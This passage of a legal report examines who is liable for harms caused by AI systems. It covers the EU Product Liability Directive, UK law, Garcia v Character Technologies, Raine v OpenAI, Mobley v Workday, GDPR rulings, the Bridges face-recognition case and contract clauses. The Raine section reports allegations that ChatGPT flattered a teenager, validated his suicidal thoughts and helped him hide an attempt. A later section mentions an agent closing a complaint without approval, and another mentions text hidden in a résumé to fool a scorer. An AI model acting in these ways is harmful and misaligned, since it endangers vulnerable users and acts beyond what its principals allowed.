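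The assessment can also cover the period after launch while the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes any time it can update the software. A fault might be impossible for anyone to find in March, but detectable with a test that researchers publish in September. A company that kept running the software unchanged would then have difficulty using the defence for an injury in December. For the same reason, a company usually cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the first sale if its own update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect.

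Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This weakens the argument, which AI companies may make, that nobody can predict every answer a model will give. An English court took a similar view under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though no test could find the virus in a particular bag. A company that knows its model sometimes invents drug doses would likewise struggle to argue that one invented dose was undiscoverable.

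The defence will not be available everywhere, because member states may depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier wording for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

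### The damage that counts

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. National law determines how much a claimant receives for pain and suffering.

Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under the Directive. For example, a family could recover the cost of restoring photographs that an AI assistant deleted, but could not get compensation under the Directive if the assistant showed those photographs to strangers. People can still claim for these harms under other laws.

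The Directive also does not cover money lost to a faulty AI agent, although a company that sells an agent under its own name would be strictly liable if a defect injured the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

### Most countries are late

At least four of the 27 member states had passed the necessary laws by early December 2026. Reed Smith counted three in late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software maker's blog post, reports that Germany, one of the twelve, published its new law on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026).

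Several countries look certain to miss the deadline. In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Poland among the countries that had not finished. On 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament.

The delay matters because a directive does not directly impose duties on private companies. An Austrian injured by software in January could not sue its maker under the Directive. She could ask the court to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for its delay. Bulgaria's draft law would avoid part of this problem by applying retroactively to products supplied after 8 December.

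### UK strict liability stops at physical products

The UK's strict liability rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. According to SCL, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a smart fridge. The Act treats electricity as a product, but the Taskforce rejected the argument that AI counts as electricity because its output travels through electrical circuits.

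In England the resident's rights could therefore depend on how the home bought the software. If the software came inside an alarm unit on her bedroom wall, she could probably bring a strict liability claim. If the home subscribed to the same program over the internet, she would probably have to prove negligence. The code and her injuries could be identical in both cases, so this distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds.

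Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland must implement the new EU Directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A care home resident in Belfast could then have a claim that a resident in Liverpool lacks.

#### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include the question of whether the definition of a product should cover intangible software, and in October 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that it should. Its *Product liability* page sets out proposals to cover software and AI systems however a company delivers them, as well as design features of social media and other online platforms. The Commission also proposes to allow compensation for destroyed data, create a new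 framework for psychiatric harm, and keep the existing defences with updates for digital products.

Adding software to the definition may not be enough. The Law Commission notes that few reported cases have relied on the Act and that claimants can find it very hard to prove defect and causation, especially in technical cases. It therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. These proposals would bring English law closer to the EU Directive.

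The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. The government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). That work will build on the Law Commission's review.

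### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have often disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on a chatbot comes from Florida.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with invented characters. That October, Garcia filed a federal lawsuit against the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as the company's two founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbots to seem like real people and had released them to children without adequate safeguards or warnings.

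The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release their earlier work because of safety concerns and had then supplied technology and support to the new business. This made the case a test of whether a supplier could be liable for a product that another company sold.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She was not prepared to accept, at such an early stage, the company's argument that the chatbot's words were speech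 protected by the US Constitution.

The judge also allowed the product claims against Google to proceed on the theory that it was a component maker. Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app and that the integration made the app defective. This theory would not cover every model developer. One that sells standard access to thousands of customers could argue that it had no part in designing any particular app.

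In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, but claimants can cite its reasoning that a chatbot app can be a product.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts for months, helped him hide evidence of an earlier attempt, and offered to draft a suicide note (Carrier Management, 2025). They also alleged that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the conversations (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

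The *First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims. Two are strict liability claims over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, and two are negligence claims on the same grounds. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the features that the parents call defective include excessive agreement with the user and an algorithm that kept conversations going.

The parents allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early, in May 2024, to get ahead of Google, cutting months of planned safety testing to one week. Tech Justice Law makes the same allegation in its complaint for Michael Lines, and also alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled the safety team. These complaints concern the original release of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to the model a year later, after Adam's death.

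A short period of testing would not by itself prove that ChatGPT was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California court can find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. In a risk-benefit case, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. OpenAI would then need evidence about how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations and what safer designs the company had considered. If the tests were as rushed as the parents allege, OpenAI may have less of this evidence. The testing history also matters to the parents' warning claims, because it could show what OpenAI knew or could have known before the launch.

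OpenAI denied liability in its first formal response, in November 2025. According to AllMind AI's short news summary, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms on age and self-harm. It said ChatGPT had offered him crisis resources more than 100 times, and it defended its mental-health testing and the rollout of GPT-4o. It also relied on clauses limiting its liability and on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The parents' lawyer, quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence, including the claim that it had rushed GPT-4o to market "without full testing".

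The 100 referrals could help either side. They support OpenAI's argument that it built a safeguard and Adam did not act on it. They also suggest that OpenAI expected suicidal users, which makes it harder to call his use of ChatGPT unforeseeable. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if it was too extraordinary to foresee. If the conversations continued through 100 referrals, a jury might also ask whether anyone had tested what happened after the first few.

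The case still appears to be pending, with no verdict or settlement reported by early December 2026. No court has found that OpenAI cut its testing short or that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Under the EU Directive, OpenAI could not have used contract terms to limit its liability to an injured person, but a court could have reduced compensation if the person's own fault contributed to the harm.

### Which companies and harms these claims reach

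Service providers face the greatest risk under the EU Directive. They sell the finished product under their own names, so an injured person does not have to find out whether the fault began in the model or in what the provider added. Model developers face a greater risk under the Directive than in English negligence law, because a claimant who proves that a model was defective need not also prove that its developer was careless. In the United States, *Garcia* suggests that developers are most exposed when they help to build the product that causes the harm. Deployers can usually avoid product claims unless they build or substantially change the software, but they can still face negligence claims over how they use it.

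The Directive would greatly help the injured resident but not the applicant who scored 58, because she lost a job opportunity and perhaps equal treatment, which it does not cover. A man whom police arrested after a false face recognition match would be in a similar position to the applicant if he suffered no injury.

Privacy cases are less clear-cut. Suppose the woman whose new address appeared in a stranger's letter became too frightened to leave home, and a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder. She could not claim compensation under the Directive for the disclosure itself, but she might be able to for the disorder if she could show that a software defect had caused it.

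## Discrimination, data protection and human rights claims

The applicant who scored 58 can still turn to discrimination law and data protection law. If a public body had rejected her, she could also rely on human rights law.

Failing to test or assess an AI system has different consequences under each of these laws. Discrimination law seldom requires an employer to test its software, but an employer that never tested may be unable to defend the results. Under data protection law, skipping a required data protection impact assessment is a breach in itself. A British public body can lose in court because it never checked whether its software was biased, even if nobody proves bias.

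### Indirect discrimination and disparate impact

A screening service that took points off every woman's score would discriminate directly by treating women worse because of their sex. A rule that applies to everyone can also discriminate, as might the retailer's rule of marking down anyone without five years of unbroken employment. British and European lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and American lawyers call a similar idea disparate impact. An employer can be liable for it without intending to disadvantage anyone.

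Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the retailer, and 300 women and 500 men score at least 60. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the US four-fifths guideline.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. American judges often look for a difference of at least two standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary by chance. The gap in this example is about nine. If only ten women and ten men had applied, and three women and five men had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be less than one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. With large numbers, even a small gap can be hard to explain by chance. Selection rates of 45% and 50% give a high ratio of 0.9, but with 10,000 applicants in each group the gap is about seven standard deviations.

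A gap alone does not make the retailer liable. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met the employer's needs equally well and excluded fewer women. In Britain, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

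### Defending a tool that nobody tested

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company had never seriously studied whether either predicted how well people did the work. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. A retailer that uses software to score applicants would be in a similar position if it had never checked whether people who score 70 make better supervisors than people who score 50. Evidence that the software agrees with human recruiters would help only a little, because the recruiters might be wrong too.

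An English employment tribunal would decide for itself whether the rule was proportionate, and the employer could rely on evidence it gathered after the applicant complained. An employer that did no assessment beforehand can therefore still succeed in its defence, but it needs evidence, which will be harder to produce if it never kept the results of its hiring.

Claimants do not have to explain how a biased system works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of their White colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. The EU's Court of Justice had gone further in *Danfoss* (1989). Workers could not understand their employer's pay system, and women earned less than men on average, so the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The applicant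 could make the same argument about a score that nobody at the retailer can explain.

In both cases, however, the workers already had the statistics, which the applicant does not.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday, a California company, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. He says another job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that employer. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

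Workday replied that the US discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include its agents. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

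Lin distinguished Workday from ordinary software companies. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program has no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part in that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the screening, and on Workday's argument the vendor would not be liable either.

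Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is different from intending it to. A vendor that tested its tool, found a gap and sold it anyway might therefore avoid liability for intentional discrimination. She let the disparate impact claims go ahead because she thought that more than 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the shared software was the cause. Like the court in *Garcia*, she was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and did not find that the tools were biased.

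If other courts follow her, the software firm in the hiring example would probably count as the retailer's agent, because recruiters never look at applicants who score below 60. The AI company would be harder to treat as an agent, because the retailer delegated nothing to it and may not know which model the service uses.

#### From one applicant to thousands

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday objected that its tools work differently for each employer and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that the applicants all alleged the same injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. More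 than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

According to HR Dive (2026), Lin held in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants lack this protection, so the age claim could still fail on appeal.

Lin ruled in June that the claimants could also bring claims under California law, although many had applied for jobs elsewhere, because they alleged that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that under this law an employer's agent can be liable even if the employer is not. One claimant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer illness from gaps in employment and medical leave. The retailer's five-year rule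 could attract the same complaint.

#### The fight over a class action

The claimants asked Lin on 14 September to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, according to BIN News' *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday says that employers decide whom to reject, and that each employer switches on and configures the three disputed features itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. By Workday's count, these people's statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and the applicants report the same rejection or silence from both groups.

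These figures suggest that a rejection from an employer that uses Workday is poor evidence that AI scored the applicant. They do not rule out an effect from the AI, because people seldom join a case like this after getting the job. Finding an effect would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants with each feature on and off. Workday says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data disclosed in the case contain no ages.

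Workday has published an audit of one disputed feature, which grades how well an application matches a job. *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* (2026) reports that an outside firm found no evidence of disparate impact by race or gender. The firm examined only six months of applications for jobs at Workday itself, in the New York City area, for the five job profiles with the most applicants. The audit is useful evidence about those jobs but weak evidence about hundreds of other employers with their own settings, and it does not cover age or disability.

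Lin will hear both of the November disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, initially backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss the case. The agency cited its own guidance on AI hiring tools, but later deleted that guidance.

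In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases less priority and to repeal or amend the rules that support them. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted a new enforcement plan that concentrates on intentional discrimination (Colosimo, 2026, *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*). On 8 December it voted two to one to rescind its 1978 standards for how employers select workers, including the four-fifths guideline (TrustList, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). It also voted to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers. The agency had used such figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

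Title VII has not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. The law firm Taft's guide, *Executive Order 14281*, confirms that people can still bring these claims against private employers under federal and state law. In January, Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, accused the EEOC's chair of ignoring the statute and Supreme Court precedent.

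The change goes further in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules with effect from 21 July 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that many states still recognise the theory.

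The retreat probably matters more for AI than for older hiring practices. An EEOC commissioner can open an investigation before any applicant has complained, and the agency can demand an employer's records. A private claimant has to suspect the software, find a lawyer and then obtain the statistics, which Mobley has been trying to do for almost four years.

### Fines and compensation for a missing DPIA

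The GDPR places the duty to carry out a DPIA on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the hiring example, the controller would normally be the retailer. If the software firm handles résumés only on the retailer's instructions, it is a "processor", which must help with the DPIA but need not do its own.

A regulator can fine a controller for a missing or inadequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) without showing that anyone suffered harm. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €3.15 million for using face recognition to spot people whom courts had barred from its stores. The fine included €500,000 for a poor impact assessment, and the company paid €2.52 million in total after a discount for prompt payment. Regulators are often more lenient. When a school in Essex began taking canteen payments by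 face recognition in 2023 without doing a DPIA, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office only reprimanded it.

Compensation is harder to get. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation to compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. One man claimed €1,000 because he felt insulted by the party it had linked him with, although the postal service had not shared the estimate with anyone. The EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove not only a breach but also that it caused them damage. The court also held that the damage need not be serious, so proven distress can be enough.

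The applicant would find causation hardest to prove. If the retailer skipped its DPIA, she would have to show that a proper one would have changed her score or what the retailer did with it. She might do better to rely on a breach that affected her directly, such as an error in her employment record or a decision that the law did not allow software to make alone. Once she had proved a breach, damage and a link between them, the retailer could avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

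English courts also require proof of damage. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because he had not tried to show what each person had suffered. He had sued under an older statute, but the ruling still discourages mass claims over small losses. A retailer that skipped a DPIA and caused slight distress to 20,000 applicants might pay a fine but hardly any compensation.

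### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. SCHUFA told her in outline how it calculated scores but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers choose what to do with the scores.

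In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The judges wanted to close a gap that could leave a loan applicant without a full explanation. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it, and under SCHUFA's argument the credit agency did not owe a full explanation because it had not refused the loan.

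The retailer relies on its screening service at least as heavily, since nobody reads a résumé that scores below 60. In the EU, the software firm could therefore count as having made the decision to reject the applicant. It would then need a legal ground for automating that decision, would usually have to offer her a human review, and would have to do a DPIA. The firm could object that SCHUFA builds scores from its own database for its own business, whereas a screening service works on each employer's instructions. That objection is weaker if the firm designs the scoring scale itself or reuses applicants' data to improve its product.

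A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse outright by citing trade secrets, but it could show them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she should see.

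British courts do not have to follow either ruling. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. A company can now fully automate most decisions if it tells people about them, lets them object and offers human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

### Public bodies and the companies that supply them

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right. A victim normally has a year to sue, and the court can award damages if it considers them necessary. The Act covers a private company only when it performs a public function. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing one, even though the council paid most of a resident's fees. Parliament later changed the law for such residents. The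 woman who lay on the floor all night could therefore rely on the Act if her council had arranged or paid for her care, but not if she had arranged and paid for it all herself.

The company that sold the alarm software, or one that sells face recognition to the police, would be even less likely to count. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that public bodies could write human rights requirements into their contracts with suppliers. Such terms would let the public body act against a supplier that had not tested its product, but would not usually give the affected person a claim of her own.

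Section 149 of the Equality Act adds the public sector equality duty, which requires a public body to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how the body makes a decision, so it may lawfully choose an option that disadvantages one group if it has properly considered the effect. It can also breach the duty without discriminating against anyone, by failing to consider how a decision might affect different groups. A court can then declare the decision unlawful or cancel it, but nobody can claim damages for the breach.

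Public bodies can fail to ask quite ordinary questions. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an attempt by the UK tax authority to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the people had not left permanently. She explained that some might have come home across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken the flight.

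### The Bridges case

From 2017 South Wales Police used cameras that scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a watchlist. If a face was similar enough to one on the list, an officer decided whether to stop the person. The system deleted everyone else's facial data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court, arguing that the cameras had scanned him twice, in the city just before Christmas and at a protest outside an arms fair. The police never stopped him. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, on three of his five grounds.

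The judges first held that using the cameras breached the right to private life, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the system. They did not think the interference itself was excessive, so Bridges would have lost on this point if the rules had been clearer.

The police had based their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) on the view that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The Court of Appeal found that they did, and therefore held that the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them. Even a detailed assessment can fail if it gets a central legal question wrong.

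The third ground was the equality duty. The police had never checked, themselves or through an independent expert, whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. An expert witness for Bridges explained that the error rates could depend on the photographs used to train it. NEC, the Japanese company that supplied the software, said it had trained the system on similar numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. But NEC would not disclose the details, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier.

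A police officer had found that 124 of 188 alerts for men were false (66%), compared with 84 of 102 alerts for women (82%). These percentages do not show whether men or women were more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the police did not know how many of each had walked past the cameras. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 men and 100,000 women, about 0.12% of the men and 0.08% of the women would have triggered a false alert, so men would have been worse off. If they had scanned 100,000 men and 50,000 women, the rate for women would have been about 0.17%, higher than the rate for men.

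The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it did not find that the software was biased. Bridges received no damages, and NEC was not a defendant.

### Police face recognition since 2020

South Wales Police started using the cameras again after revising its policy, and in 2022 the College of Policing issued national guidance on watchlists and on where forces may use the technology. The National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used in South Wales and London in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women at a match threshold of 0.6, but lower thresholds produced more false matches for Black people. A force that keeps to the tested setting can now cite the evidence that was missing in *Bridges*.

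The search of custody photographs raises a different legal question because police chiefs knew about the bias when they returned to the lower threshold. Unlike South Wales Police, they had asked whether the software was biased. Whether they complied with the equality duty would depend on how seriously they considered that bias, and a court would expect records showing that they weighed the extra leads against the extra false matches for Black and Asian people.

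Use of the live cameras has grown much faster than the law. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates counted nearly 4.7 million faces scanned in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. The government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. Two months later, Stephenson observed that police had first used the technology in 2016 and that the government was only then looking into regulating it.

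### Who is exposed at each stage

| | Discrimination law | Data protection law | Human Rights Act and equality duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a missing check | Seldom unlawful in itself, but can leave the employer unable to justify its results | A breach if the law required a DPIA, though compensation needs proof of damage | Can breach the equality duty even if nobody proves bias |
| Model developer | Little exposure unless it takes part in decisions about people | Liable for how it uses personal data itself, for example in training | Almost none |
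| Service provider | In the US, possibly liable as the employers' agent under *Mobley* | Exposed if it is a controller, and more so under *SCHUFA* if customers rely heavily on its scores | Only for public functions that it performs itself |
| Deployer | Most exposed, because it makes or delegates the decision | Most exposed, because it is usually the controller | Fully exposed if it is a public body, and otherwise usually not at all |

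In the UK or the EU, the woman who scored 58 could start by asking the retailer for a copy of her personal data, which it must normally provide free within a month. She might learn her score and realise that no recruiter had read her résumé. To prove indirect discrimination, she would still need the pass rates for women and men, and to get them she might have to bring a claim and ask the tribunal to order the retailer to disclose them.

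## How responsibility moves between the companies

Suppose the care home pays £100,000 to the resident who lay on the floor all night. It believes the alarm software was mainly to blame, so it asks the supplier for the money. Their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, or £20,000. The supplier pays that and asks the developer of the model inside its software to reimburse it. The developer's terms offer the model "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, so the developer pays nothing.

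The home is left with £80,000 of the loss, even if the fault began in the model. Its insurer may cover that sum and then raise the premium.

The resident still keeps her £100,000. She signed neither contract, and in English law two companies cannot normally agree to take away a third person's rights. If the home had gone bankrupt before paying, she could have sued the supplier for the whole amount, because the £20,000 cap limits only what the home can recover. She would have had to prove that the supplier was negligent.

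People who use a chatbot themselves have usually accepted its terms. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, compared the terms of four consumer AI products. All four left users with the risk of relying on the output, and none expressly included a duty of loyalty to them. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to avoid liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit other kinds of liability only if the term is fair.

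### What the contracts contain

Contracts are the main and often the only basis for deciding which company in the chain pays, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A few kinds of clause largely determine the outcome.

A warranty is a promise about the product. The home would have been much better protected if the supplier had given a warranty that it had tested the software on recordings of frail people calling for help. Without one, the home has to argue about what the supplier's general duties included. If the supplier had lied about running the test, the cap would not protect the supplier, because English law does not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud.

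OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic disclaim any warranty that their AI's output is accurate, according to a comparison of their terms by Reworked, a trade publication. OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Microsoft makes users responsible for how they use Copilot's output and does not guarantee that it is suitable for making decisions. The terms also exclude liability for "consequential" losses, and a developer might argue that these include money a customer paid to an injured person.

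An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, often without requiring proof that anyone broke the contract. Some protect the customer. For example, since 2023 all four of these developers have offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. Those offers do not cover discrimination or injury, but they show that if enough customers demand it, developers will take on a legal risk they cannot eliminate.

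Other indemnities protect the supplier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing*, an early version of Anthropic's terms required businesses that connected to its models to cover Anthropic against essentially any claim related to that access, even if they had followed all its rules. A clause like this could leave the home with the entire loss. English courts have enforced similar clauses between businesses. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a careless digger driver killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow won damages from the firm that had hired out the digger and its driver, and the Court of Appeal let the firm recover the money from its customer under the hire contract.

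A liability cap limits the total that one company can recover from another. Reworked found that the large developers typically set it at the previous twelve months' fees, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that AI suppliers often limit their liability to a fraction of the fees. If the alarm supplier paid £1,500 a year for its model, a cap of twelve months' fees would let it recover at most 1.5% of the £100,000, even without the disclaimer.

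Liability caps can also discourage testing. If a £50,000 test would prevent one £100,000 claim on average, a supplier that had to pay the full claim would run the test. A supplier whose cap limited its loss to £20,000 would save money by skipping it.

Developers can reasonably argue for some limit on their liability for faults that nobody knew about. If the same fault injured one resident in each of 10,000 homes, claims of £100,000 each would come to £1 billion, which a developer that earned £1,500 from each supplier could not pay. But this is a poor reason to apply the same cap to a fault that the developer found and did not disclose.

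#### Rules about use and testing

Developers' usage policies limit what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and housing without human review. Google adopted a similar rule in 2024. The retailer whose recruiters never read a résumé that scores below 60 would probably be breaking such rules, and the software firm that designed the service might be too. The developer could then suspend their access or refuse to honour an indemnity.

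Such a ban could also count against the developer in a negligence claim, because a company that has forbidden unsupervised hiring decisions has foreseen them. A court might then ask whether the developer enforced the ban or only published it.

Some terms restrict testing. Developers commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or reverse-engineer it. The software firm has to know whether a sentence hidden in a résumé can fool its scorer, but testing this could look like a forbidden attack unless the developer has given permission. Software companies have also banned customers from publishing test results since the 1980s, when the computer scientist David DeWitt published an unflattering comparison of Oracle's database. A retailer bound by such a clause could find a bias but be unable to warn other employers.

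Data protection law partly overrides these restrictions. A company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must give the customer the information needed to check its compliance and allow audits. The barrister Louise Hooper urged the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" by appeals to trade secrets. She argued that outsiders need to know what goes into a system and that the company tests its output properly for human rights breaches, but do not need the company's commercial secrets.

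AI agents make older contracts riskier for the customer. Many companies still buy agents under terms written for software that did only what a person told it to. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that under many such agreements, the customer bears the risk of whatever the agent does. If a council's agent closed a tenant's complaint without approval, the contract might treat this as the council's own act.

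### When a court ignores a cap

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a company's standard terms. The court considers each side's bargaining power and who could more easily have insured against the loss.

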